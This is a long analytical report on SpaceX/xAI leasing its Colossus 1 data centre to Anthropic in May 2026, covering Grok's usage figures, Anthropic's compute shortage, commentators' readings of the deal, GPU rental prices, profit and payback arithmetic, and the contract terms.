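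Apptopia's data also suggest that many people use Grok inside X. In the United States, only about 5% of people who used the X app in early 2026 also used the Grok app. Worldwide, 21% of the people in SpaceX's combined total used Grok's features. Someone who tags Grok once under a post counts towards the 21% but not towards any estimate of the Grok app's users.

SpaceX also counts users by the month, which gives occasional users as much weight as regular ones. If 30 million people each use Grok once in a 30-day month, they add 30 million to its monthly users but only one million, on average, to its daily users.

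The count of monthly users has other weaknesses. SpaceX includes only registered accounts and tries not to count people twice, but calls the result an estimate. It warns that a broader figure, 1.3 billion accounts active over a year, may include bots and spam accounts, but does not mention removing them in its definition of monthly users.

SpaceX compared December with March, which leaves out both the January peak and the fall in April. Outside estimates also rose between those months. Grok's share in Apptopia's US data was higher in March than in December, and its worldwide daily use was 56% higher in the first quarter than in the previous one. Ending the comparison in March favoured Grok, but it was not unusual, because the accounts in the prospectus also ended that month.

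Downloads can fall while the number of users is still rising, because they measure only new arrivals:

users next month = users now − people who leave + new users + people who return

Similarweb estimated that Grok's app had 60 million monthly users in January. If Apptopia's 36% churn rate for the US applied each month worldwide, about 22 million users would leave every month. January's 20 million or more downloads would replace nearly all of them, but April's 8.3 million would replace fewer than half. Some former users also come back, which reduces the loss. The number of users would therefore start to fall some time after downloads peaked, as it seems to have done in March and April.

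### Grok's position at the time of the lease

By early May, Grok's downloads had fallen by more than half since January, and its daily users had been declining since March. The share of Americans paying for it had stayed flat. Grok still had far more users than a year earlier, and somewhat more companies used it. Use inside X had probably grown until March, but there is no public figure for April.

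Even while Grok was growing, xAI had been adding computing power much faster than Grok was gaining customers. The recent decline is a poor explanation for the spare capacity at Colossus 1, because it began only about two months before the lease and a loss of 1.7 million daily app users is small for a data centre of that size.

App users are also a poor guide to how much computing power a company needs. In April, Claude had less than twice as many daily app users as Grok, yet Anthropic was severely short of GPUs. Much of the demand for Claude came from businesses, which often connect AI models directly to their own software. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that app data miss this use. Coding assistants in particular can keep GPUs busy for long periods while serving a single customer. Grok's weakness among businesses therefore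 supports Rolfes's explanation better than the fall in its downloads does.

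## 6 May 2026: the lease to Anthropic and how observers read it

Anthropic announced the lease in San Francisco at a conference for software developers, the customers whose demand had outgrown its supply of GPUs. Anthropic's head of product, Ami Vora, told the audience that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceXAI published a short statement the same day. Neither company's statement mentioned Grok, but much of the commentary over the next two weeks was about what the lease meant for it.

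### The announcement

Anthropic was to get the whole site, with its 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, "within the month". It planned to use them to serve subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies gave no price. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that SpaceX would receive $3 billion to $4 billion a year, more than $2.5 billion of it cash profit (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). That profit figure leaves out depreciation because SpaceX had already paid for the chips.

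Both statements described a lease of only Colossus 1. Two weeks later, SpaceX's prospectus revealed that Anthropic was also getting part of Colossus 2, so the first commentators had been judging only part of the deal.

Anthropic also "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of computing in orbit, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight. This was not a commitment, and SpaceXAI made the idea conditional on solving the engineering problems. SpaceX expected to launch its first computing satellites in 2028 at the earliest. But Musk had justified merging xAI into SpaceX partly by the prospect of data centres in orbit, so even non-binding interest from a leading lab was useful just before a share sale.

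### Why Anthropic was short of computing power

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reported Dario Amodei's remarks about growth under a headline that exaggerates them. The 80 is an annual rate. A company growing steadily at that rate multiplies its size each quarter by the fourth root of 80:

planned growth: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times per quarter

actual growth: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times per quarter

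Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025. By this arithmetic, it had planned for about $16 billion by the end of March but was heading for $27 billion. VentureBeat reports $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, so Amodei's figure looks roughly right, though it may include some of April's growth. If customers' use of GPUs rose in line with revenue, then after three months Anthropic needed about two-thirds more computing power than it had planned for.

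Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool that reads a customer's code, plans changes and makes them by itself. VentureBeat reports that developers who use it spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Anthropic responded by capping how much subscribers could use Claude in any five-hour period and lowering the caps at busy times. The service was still unreliable. Morningstar put the recent availability of Anthropic's core services at about 99.1%, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Some users said on social media that they were cancelling their subscriptions. Some of their complaints were about problems that more GPUs would not have fixed. Anthropic admitted in late April that three bugs had affected Claude Code since 4 March, and that its own tests had missed them.

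On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour caps on most paid plans and stopped lowering them at busy times for Pro and Max subscribers. It also let developers send more requests to its Opus models. These changes took effect immediately, before SpaceX had handed over all of Colossus 1, and Anthropic gave its other recent deals part of the credit. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists them:

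| Partner | Size | Timing, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | Over 300 MW | Within the month |
| Amazon | Up to 5,000 MW | Nearly 1,000 MW by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5,000 MW | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | – |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | – |

Colossus 1 was only about 3% of the size of the Amazon and Google deals combined, but it was already running. *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026), by Arnal Dayaratna of the market research firm IDC, argues that Anthropic preferred Colossus 1 to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because it offered a larger, more concentrated block of capacity.

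The site also had a bad reputation because of its gas turbines. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the choice "a really bad look" in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). He quoted Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centres against their critics: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Anthropic must have wanted the capacity badly to accept this criticism.

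### Musk's change of mind

Relations between the two companies had been poor all year. In January, Anthropic reportedly cut off xAI's access to Claude. Musk called this "not good for their karma" but also praised Claude's coding. In February, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. Musk replied on X that Anthropic's AI hated white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. In March, he asked whether any company was more hypocritical than Anthropic.

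On 6 May, Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before to find out how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He said that nobody had "set off my evil detector" and that Claude would "probably be good" as long as Anthropic kept examining itself critically.

Observers suspected more practical motives. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal was about SpaceX's share sale, for which SpaceX had filed confidentially on 1 April, and had little to do with Anthropic itself. Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher quoted by Axios, pointed instead to Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor: "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner." Both motives existed before the week of meetings, and they explain the timing and the choice of tenant better than the good impressions from those meetings do.

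Musk then wrote that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps to benefit humanity, just as it launches satellites for its competitors on fair terms. He added that SpaceX could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Neither company's announcement mentioned such a right, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract included one.

Willison objected that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, which "sounds like a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". Musk's comparison with satellites supports this objection. A competitor no longer depends on SpaceX once its satellite is in orbit, but the owner of a data centre can shut out a tenant at any time. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years. He worried more about Musk, who "can change his mind", than about the wording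 of any clause. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for the next three, six and twelve months.

The right to reclaim the compute mattered less than it first seemed, because either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to the June prospectus. Musk could therefore get Colossus 1 back without accusing Claude of anything. In July, an X user suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting it off. Musk replied that he would never do so "in a way that hurt them badly", as reported in the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic*. This was reassuring, but it was only another post, and he had reversed his earlier posts within three months.

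### Giving up on the frontier

In a post quoted by Morningstar, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick called the lease "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", that is, one of the most capable models of its time. He argued that a lab trying to stay on the frontier does not give up training or inference capacity.

This accurately described how leading labs behaved in May 2026, and Anthropic was the obvious example. But the argument holds only if the capacity xAI gave up would have helped it stay at the frontier. That is doubtful for training, because the site had mixed chips and a poor connection to Colossus 2, where Grok 5 was already in training. Willison called it a misconception that xAI was selling all its capacity and giving up on Grok, because xAI was keeping the larger site. On 11 June he added a note that Anthropic had booked capacity there too.

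Mollick's point about inference is harder to answer, because Colossus 1 was well suited to inference. Willison noticed a possible downside for Grok's customers. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers it would withdraw eight models on 15 May, including Grok 4.1 Fast, released only in November. One developer, who had just spent time and money moving to that model, vowed never to depend on an xAI product again.

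Willison asked whether those models had been running at Colossus 1, but had no evidence that they were. Labs regularly retire old models, though ten days is very short notice. If xAI retired these to make room for Anthropic, it gave up some goodwill among developers, with whom Grok was already weak.

The lease shows that xAI expected to gain more from the rent than from using another 300 megawatts of older chips for Grok, but not how much computing power xAI thought it needed to compete. A lab could make the same choice because it had stopped trying to compete, or because it had enough newer chips for its next model and needed the money.

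### Becoming a cloud company

Martin Peers of The Information asked whether xAI was "the next CoreWeave". He wrote that companies with leading models are constantly looking for more capacity, and that for most of them renting out their own is "unheard of". He thought the simplest explanation was that Grok was not getting much traction. TechCrunch made a similar comparison on 7 May in *Is xAI a neocloud now?*, contrasting xAI with Google and Meta, which keep compute for their own products.

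Google is a poor example, because it runs one of the largest cloud businesses and had just agreed to supply Anthropic with over 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1. Claude competes with Google's Gemini as directly as it does with Grok, but the deal doesn't imply that Google is abandoning Gemini. Renting to a rival is therefore weak evidence about a lab's own models.

xAI's change of plan is better evidence, because xAI built Colossus 1 for Grok and looked for another use afterwards, whereas Google has been building data centres for outside customers for years. Chkaiban estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. The lease fits that difference in demand well, but it adds little to the existing evidence from Grok's user and revenue figures.

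Peers also mentioned a deal with Cursor, a start-up that makes AI coding software, as a sign that xAI was becoming a cloud firm. SpaceX did agree in April to supply Cursor with GPUs, but the two companies also agreed to improve models together, including Grok, and SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX told investors that it wanted Cursor's data on how programmers work to train its models. A company interested only in renting out computing power would have little use for any of this, so the deal is better evidence that xAI still wanted to compete.

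Whether xAI counted as a neocloud also depends on the measure used. By Chkaiban's estimate, the rent from a single tenant would roughly equal the AI segment's entire 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion, so the segment was about to earn much of its revenue from renting out computing power. It was still a model developer by research spending, which was running at more than $9 billion a year.

### Musk as a builder

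Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software*, a column dated 15 May, welcomed the lease as a return to what Musk does well. Starlink is the largest satellite network ever built, and Tesla runs the world's largest fast-charging network. His software has a weaker record. X lost users and advertisers after he bought it, and Tesla's self-driving technology has repeatedly fallen short of its promises. The column says that nearly half of the data centres planned in the US for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, while Musk had found ways around the shortages of power and equipment. It also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who considered xAI "not well-suited" to competing on models, temperamentally or economically.

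Krietzberg concluded in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, an article for the news site Puck, that the lease was more of a pivot than a surrender. Tejas Dessai, director of thematic research at the fund company Global X, told him that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working for them". Dessai thought the race to develop models might already be over, but that infrastructure still offered plenty of opportunity. The fund manager Cathie Wood, a longtime supporter of Musk, forecast that the lease would turn heavy losses at Colossus into significant profit.

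This is the most flattering explanation for shareholders, and some who offered it had money at stake. Jennifer Pruitt told Krietzberg that the AI race was also about compute, power and infrastructure. She manages money for Liberty Street, an investor in SpaceX.

The column's evidence is also mixed. It cites the 11% utilization figure as a sign of weak demand for Grok, but such low utilization is partly an infrastructure failure. That counts against the column's argument, as does the poor connection between the sites. Musk's demonstrated advantage is in building quickly, and the construction dates had established that before Anthropic signed.

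The lease also showed that another lab would pay for the result. But Anthropic was desperate, and most of the capacity it had ordered elsewhere had not yet arrived. One lease signed during a shortage doesn't show what the same GPUs will earn once Amazon's and Google's new data centres are running. Moore also doubted that SpaceX could easily compete with Amazon Web Services. He told Roytburg that governments and large companies choose data centres mainly by location and want backup in case one fails. A single site in Memphis, however large, can't offer them a choice of countries or a backup site.

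### SpaceX's answer

In its June prospectus, SpaceX told investors that it had a "dual monetization strategy", using some of its compute for Grok and renting out the rest. It said it had "sufficient capacity" to train and run its own models while meeting its obligations to Anthropic, and that it could take capacity back for its own projects if necessary. It also expected its next models to grow towards several trillion parameters, which suggests that it did not plan to stop developing them.

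Musk's announcement that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company doesn't contradict this. He wrote that what remained would be "SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX", as quoted in Bernama's *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company* (2026). He was describing a change of legal structure, with Grok still on sale.

A prospectus deserves more weight than a post on X, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But a lab can have "sufficient" capacity either because it has built a lot or because few people use its models, and both were true of xAI. SpaceX also argues in the prospectus that the ability to add compute quickly will decide who leads in AI. By that reasoning, every GPU it rents to Anthropic helps a competitor and holds Grok back.

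SpaceX probably gave up little by leasing out Colossus 1. Its case for also leasing part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic is weaker, because xAI was training Grok 5 in the same complex and could have used those GPUs much more easily than the ones in Colossus 1.

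## May 2026: Cathie Wood's profit forecast and its arithmetic

Cathie Wood, who runs the fund company ARK Invest, published her forecast on X on the weekend of 9–10 May, a few days after the lease. She wrote that the Anthropic deal was taking xAI "from massive losses at Colossus to significant profitability as a neocloud", and estimated the rent at $5 billion to $6 billion a year or more. According to Benzinga's *Gwyneth Paltrow, Elon Musk And The 'Brilliant' SpaceX-Anthropic Move?*, the post went viral because Wood tagged the actress Gwyneth Paltrow when she meant to congratulate SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell.

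The price was still secret, and Wood's estimate was higher than most. Antoine Chkaiban had estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year, and Advisor Perspectives cited estimates of $3 billion to $5 billion. A speaker quoted in Podcast Digest's *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly?* expected $4 billion to $5 billion in 2026.

ARK had money at stake in SpaceX, which made up nearly a fifth of one ARK fund in late May, according to the Miami Herald. *Who Is Cathie Wood?* (Roshan, 2026) reported that ARK added 3.29 million shares when SpaceX listed in June. A few days later, Webull valued ARK's position at $664 million. *Cathie Wood just bought the SpaceX dip again* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that ARK bought more in July and sold its shares in the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

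ARK also owned part of CoreWeave, another company that rents computing power to Anthropic. ARK bought $55 million of CoreWeave shares in April, according to LatestLY. By July its main fund held 1.6 million shares worth about $146 million, according to AllMind AI's *Cathie Wood Is Doubling Down on This AI Stock During the Sell-Off*. Wood therefore had an interest in persuading people that renting out GPUs is profitable, but her estimate is easy to check against market prices.

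### The rent per GPU

Companies usually quote rents for GPUs by the hour. Anthropic pays for Colossus 1 around the clock, whether or not it keeps every chip busy, so the calculation is simple:

220,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 1.93 billion GPU-hours a year

$5 billion ÷ 1.93 billion = $2.59 per GPU-hour

$6 billion ÷ 1.93 billion = $3.11 per GPU-hour

GPU rents were rising quickly that spring. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, used an index from the data firm Ornn to follow spot prices (prices for short rentals) for newer chips. A guide to the *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* gives the H100's price in late May on two competing indices.

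| Chip | Type of price | Date | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| H100 | One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100 | Index | Late May 2026 | $2.63–2.64 |
| H200 | Spot | Late April 2026 | $3.15 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Spot | Early March 2026 | $2.31 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Spot | Late April 2026 | $4.95 |

The April spot prices may have been a temporary spike. Ornn's H100 index rose to about $3.20 and then dropped to $2.63, while the competing index climbed slowly to almost the same level.

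Colossus 1 would earn $5.4 billion a year if its 200,000 older chips rented for $2.35 an hour each and its 30,000 Blackwells for $4.95. Wood's estimate was therefore close to the market price.

Large tenants often pay less than that. Clouded Judgement's *The Neocloud Boom* (2026) puts a neocloud's usual annual income at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt. A 340-megawatt site would therefore earn between $3.4 billion and $4.1 billion a year, almost exactly Chkaiban's estimate. Chkaiban's and Wood's figures differ by about as much as ordinary neocloud contract prices differ from that spring's shortage prices.

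Both guessed too low. On 20 May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $15 billion a year, although this also covered part of Colossus 2. Anthropic got about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, so the rent works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour.

Newer chips explain part of the difference. If the extra 105,000 GPUs were all Blackwells, Anthropic was renting about 190,000 older chips and 135,000 Blackwells. At $2.35 and $4.95 an hour, these would cost $9.8 billion a year, or $3.43 per GPU-hour on average. Anthropic agreed to pay about 50% more than that.

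Scarcity probably accounts for much of the rest. SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and that half of the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64. Some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200. Anthropic needed hundreds of thousands of GPUs within weeks, and almost nobody else could have supplied them. Clouded Judgement estimated the price at about $30 million per megawatt and suggested that Anthropic might also have accepted a high rent because it could leave at 90 days' notice.

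Three of Wood's colleagues had expected such premiums. According to a summary of an ARK podcast, *SpaceX And Anthropic Partnership* (Downing, Korus and Winton, 2026), they thought AI developers would pay 50% to 100% extra for immediately available computing power.

### A profit calculation for Colossus 1

xAI could lose money even at a high rent if the chips become obsolete before it recovers their cost. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion. Clouded Judgement puts computing equipment at 70% of the cost of a data centre with mostly Blackwell chips. If that share applies here, xAI spent about $9 billion on equipment and $3.9 billion on the building, power and cooling.

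SpaceX deducts the cost of such assets in equal amounts over their expected useful lives. A commenter in *SpaceX S-1*, an online discussion of the prospectus, says the period for chips is 5.5 years. SpaceX lists useful lives among the estimates that require significant judgement, and its managers can revise them.

The other inputs here are rough assumptions:

- The building, power and cooling systems last 20 years.
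- The site uses 425 megawatts including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which costs $0.3 billion a year.
- Staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes cost another $0.4 billion.
- xAI borrowed half of the $12.9 billion at 10%, so it pays about $0.65 billion a year in interest.

Depreciation is then $1.64 billion a year on the equipment and $0.19 billion on everything else. With rent of $5.5 billion, the middle of Wood's range, the result is:

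operating income: 5.5 − 0.7 − 1.83 = $2.97 billion a year

profit after interest: 2.97 − 0.65 = $2.3 billion a year

The table shows the profit or loss after interest, in billions of dollars a year, for other rents and chip lives:

| Annual rent | Rent per GPU-hour | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 4 years | Chips last 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion | $1.30 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
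| $3.5 billion | $1.82 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| $5.5 billion | $2.85 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 |

At Wood's rent, Colossus 1 makes money even if the chips last only three years. At the middle of Chkaiban's range, it makes a small profit or a loss depending on how long the chips last. The site breaks even at about $1.65 per GPU-hour if the chips last 5.5 years, and at $2.36 if they last three.

This estimate of running costs may be too low. McKinsey calculated that running a single Blackwell GPU takes 38% of its rent. At that rate, the running costs here would be $2.1 billion instead of $0.7 billion. Colossus 1 would then make $0.9 billion a year if its chips lasted 5.5 years, and lose $0.4 billion a year if they lasted three.

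The table also assumes that xAI collects the same rent for the whole life of the chips. The first 100,000 chips had been running for 20 months when Anthropic signed. If they last three years, xAI has to replace them by September 2027, only 16 months into the lease.

Wood was probably right, then, that Colossus 1 could be profitable as a rented site. But the "massive losses" in SpaceX's accounts are those of the whole AI segment, not only its data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment lost money at an annual rate of $9.9 billion. Those losses already included the depreciation of Colossus 1, so the lease would have improved the annual result by at least $4.8 billion ($5.5 billion in rent minus at most $0.7 billion in running costs). The segment would still have lost about $5 billion a year.

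The $15 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay would cover the segment's losses at the first-quarter rate only if its other costs stopped growing.

### Half the investment back in a year

Wood made a bolder claim in June, after SpaceX had disclosed the price. In an ARK video quoted in CEOInterviews' *Cathie Wood on AI infrastructure*, she said that SpaceX had built Colossus 1 and 2 for roughly $30 billion and that Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year would recover half that cost in one year. She called this "mind-blowing", but warned she might not have the figures exactly right.

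The $30 billion is a fair guess. The AI segment had spent $26.1 billion on capital expenditure from the start of 2024 to March 2026, and was spending another $7.7 billion a quarter.

Wood compared the cost of both sites with the rent for only part of them, which makes the deal look worse than it was. By Epoch AI's figures, the last 30,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 added $2.4 billion to its cost, or $80,000 each including power and cooling. If the 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 also cost $80,000 each, Anthropic was renting about $21 billion of assets, and a year's rent would be 70% of that.

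But she also treated all of the rent as a return on the investment. Electricity, staff and repairs would take roughly $1 billion of the $15 billion, before interest. That leaves about $14 billion a year, enough to pay back $21 billion in 18 months or $30 billion in just over two years. Her claim is therefore roughly right about cash, provided that Anthropic stays, but the return she describes is not a profit margin, because the chips lose value throughout.

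Her colleagues took the same shortcut in May. They divided the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, about $60 billion, by a yearly rent of $15 billion and concluded that a neocloud would get its money back in four years. They deducted nothing for running costs or interest, so an ordinary neocloud would need longer, and by then its chips might be close to worthless. Anthropic was paying $15 billion for about half a gigawatt, which is why SpaceX could hope to recover its money so much sooner.

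### The construction cost that SpaceX deleted

An even more optimistic calculation used a figure that SpaceX removed from its prospectus. In an earlier draft seen by the data firm PitchBook, SpaceX put the cost of building Colossus 2's first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* compared this with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month. The article calculated that recovery would take only 2.2 months even if the cost were twice as high.

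The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, or 480 per megawatt. If the figure included them, each GPU would have cost at most about $5,600, even if the building had cost nothing. ARK's estimate of $30 billion for the GPUs in a one-gigawatt data centre implies a price of about $62,000 each.

The benchmark also appears to cover only construction costs. It works out to about $11 million per megawatt (four times $2.7 million), while Clouded Judgement puts a complete data centre at about $50 million per megawatt, of which roughly $15 million is for the building, power, cooling and land.

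Morningstar's 2.2 months implies a site of about 500 megawatts. Adding ARK's estimate for GPUs and other computing equipment, $40 million per megawatt, changes the result completely:

500 MW × ($2.7 million + $40 million) = $21.4 billion

$21.4 billion ÷ $1.25 billion a month ≈ 17 months

This agrees well with the estimate based on Epoch AI's figures. Seventeen months of rent is still a very quick return for the industry, but it is well over ten times Morningstar's figure. The deleted number is some evidence that xAI builds cheaply, but construction is the smaller part of the cost, and xAI has to buy its chips from Nvidia like everyone else. If equipment costs $40 million per megawatt, cutting construction costs from $11 million to $2.7 million per megawatt would save only about 16% of the total.

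### Thin margins at other neoclouds

CoreWeave's results show that a GPU rental company can lose money even while its revenue grows quickly. Its revenue more than doubled to $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its losses also doubled, and it used almost $6 billion more cash than it generated, according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026). *Coreweave (and Nebius NV)*, by the investment blogger sanj2f3, reports an operating loss of $49 million for the quarter and interest costs of $640 million, about a quarter of revenue. Analysts also expected Nebius and other neoclouds to make net losses over the following year, according to Tiger Brokers' *Neocloud Stocks Like CoreWeave Are Having a Moment*.

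Those who favour the lease can reply that CoreWeave's results reflect its rapid expansion. CoreWeave pays for new data centres with debt long before they bring in rent, whereas Colossus 1 was already complete and Anthropic rented every chip at once. SpaceX's rent per megawatt is also nearly three times CoreWeave's, according to Clouded Judgement's figures. These are good arguments for the Anthropic lease, but weaker ones for turning xAI into a permanent neocloud. To grow, xAI would have to keep building, as CoreWeave does, and it could not count on finding such a desperate tenant every time.

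Advisor Perspectives went further and argued that leasing out computers has much better margins than selling AI. ARK's estimates suggest that the better option depends on how many customers a lab has. Its analysts calculated that a gigawatt of computing power brings in about $15 billion a year when rented out and $30 billion when used to run AI models that the lab sells. A lab with enough paying users would earn more by keeping its GPUs, although it would also have to pay for research. Leasing was the better choice for xAI because it had too few customers to use all of the data center's capacity.

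### What investors pay for a neocloud

The stock market valued neoclouds much less generously than AI developers. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion when it took the company over in February. CoreWeave had similar computing capacity, but its shares were worth less than a third as much. If xAI was becoming a neocloud, its owners might gain rental income but lose much of the value investors had placed on its AI models.

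In May, according to Clouded Judgement, CoreWeave's enterprise value (the value of its shares and debt, minus its cash) was about six times its expected revenue for the next year, and Nebius's was about ten times. At those ratios, Anthropic's $15 billion would make the rental business worth between $90 billion and $150 billion. By 19 August, Tiger Brokers showed CoreWeave's shares at 2.3 times expected sales and Nebius's at 6.9 times. These later ratios leave out debt, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest how uncertain any such valuation is.

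One reply is that the $250 billion also paid for X, Grok and the prospect of data centres in orbit, none of which SpaceX gave up. Another is that investors might compare SpaceX with Amazon or Microsoft instead of CoreWeave. Roytburg's analysts thought Musk needed investors to make that comparison before the share sale, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon traded at about twice as high a multiple of expected earnings as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But Amazon and Microsoft have thousands of cloud customers, and in May SpaceX had only Anthropic and Cursor.

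### Ageing chips and falling demand

The H100's rent rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected it to fall steeply once Blackwell chips became common, and analysts had criticised companies that spread the cost of GPUs over six years. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same prices they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028. Higher rents also lengthen a chip's useful life, because a chip is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep.

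This is strong evidence against a three-year life, but old chips do lose value eventually. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracked advertised prices from October 2024 to November 2026:

| Generation | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later (including B200) | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020–2023 (including H100 and H200) | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The middle group held its value, while the oldest chips lost 40% of theirs. At the November prices, Colossus 1 would earn about $4.1 billion a year, which is less than Wood forecast but enough for a profit if the chips last at least four years. This figure probably underestimates Colossus 1's market value, because the middle group includes cheaper chips than the H100.

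The rent rose by 40% in five months, and it could also fall quickly. SemiAnalysis expected further increases in the spring, but said the many new GB300 clusters due in 2026 were worth watching. Other companies with spare GPUs could also start renting them out. When Meta suggested in July that it might do so, CoreWeave's shares fell by 14%, according to AllMind AI.

Musk became less optimistic about the industry. In October he predicted a shakeout among neoclouds as lenders became less willing to finance AI infrastructure (Wheatley, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts neocloud shakeout as credit for AI infrastructure dries up*). A shakeout might help SpaceX by removing weaker competitors, since SpaceX has Starlink's profits to fall back on. But bankrupt neoclouds would leave behind many GPUs, and whoever bought them cheaply could afford to charge less than SpaceX.

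CoreWeave has some protection against a fall in rents. According to *Elon Musk's New Role* (Ehsan, 2026), it had nearly $100 billion of orders in May, mostly under long contracts that oblige customers to pay whether or not they use the GPUs. SpaceX charged a much higher rent, but its tenant, Anthropic, could leave at short notice. If market rents fell by half, Anthropic would have a strong reason to renegotiate or go elsewhere, and the payback period of 17 or 18 months depends on Anthropic staying at the current rent.

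## 20 May to 12 June 2026: the contract terms and Musk's search for more customers

SpaceX first published its prospectus on 20 May 2026, two weeks after announcing the lease. It showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total over three years at nearly $45 billion. But either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could be sure of only a small part of that money.

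### The price and what it bought

The companies had signed the contract on 3 May, three days before the announcement, according to a prospectus note quoted in TechCrunch's *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic was renting GPUs in both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said it would add GB200 systems at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity, but SpaceX did not disclose the size of the reduction.

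The full rent of $15 billion a year equalled 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue and half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April, which was $30 billion.

### More customers wanted

SpaceX said in its prospectus that it expected "to enter into additional similar services contracts". Musk said the company was already talking to others about such deals, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. On 28 May, Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reported that he described SpaceX as a large-scale supplier of AI computing. He expected this service to grow a lot, particularly once SpaceX had data centres in orbit.

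Anthropic was the only tenant known to be paying rent. SpaceX also supplied GPUs to Cursor but disclosed no rent from that agreement. If SpaceX gave up its option to buy Cursor, it would owe Cursor $10 billion: a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services.

SpaceX said that its "dual monetization strategy" of running Grok and renting out GPUs gave it "multiple pathways to generate returns on invested capital". It estimated the potential market for AI applications in business, Grok's side of the plan, at $22.7 trillion, and the market for AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion. But Grok had probably earned no more than about $380 million in 2025, and the rent from Anthropic would bring in about 40 times as much each year.

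### "A 180 day lease"

On 28 May, an X user suggested that Anthropic had the data centre for three years. Musk replied that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years", although "that may be what happens". NDTV's *SpaceX Signed Anthropic Deal Only For 180 Days* quotes him as describing "a 180-day lease" with "mutual cancellation thereafter" on 90 days' notice. He added that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". He wrote that SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but he had warned Anthropic that SpaceX might want the GPUs back "if compute gets super tight".

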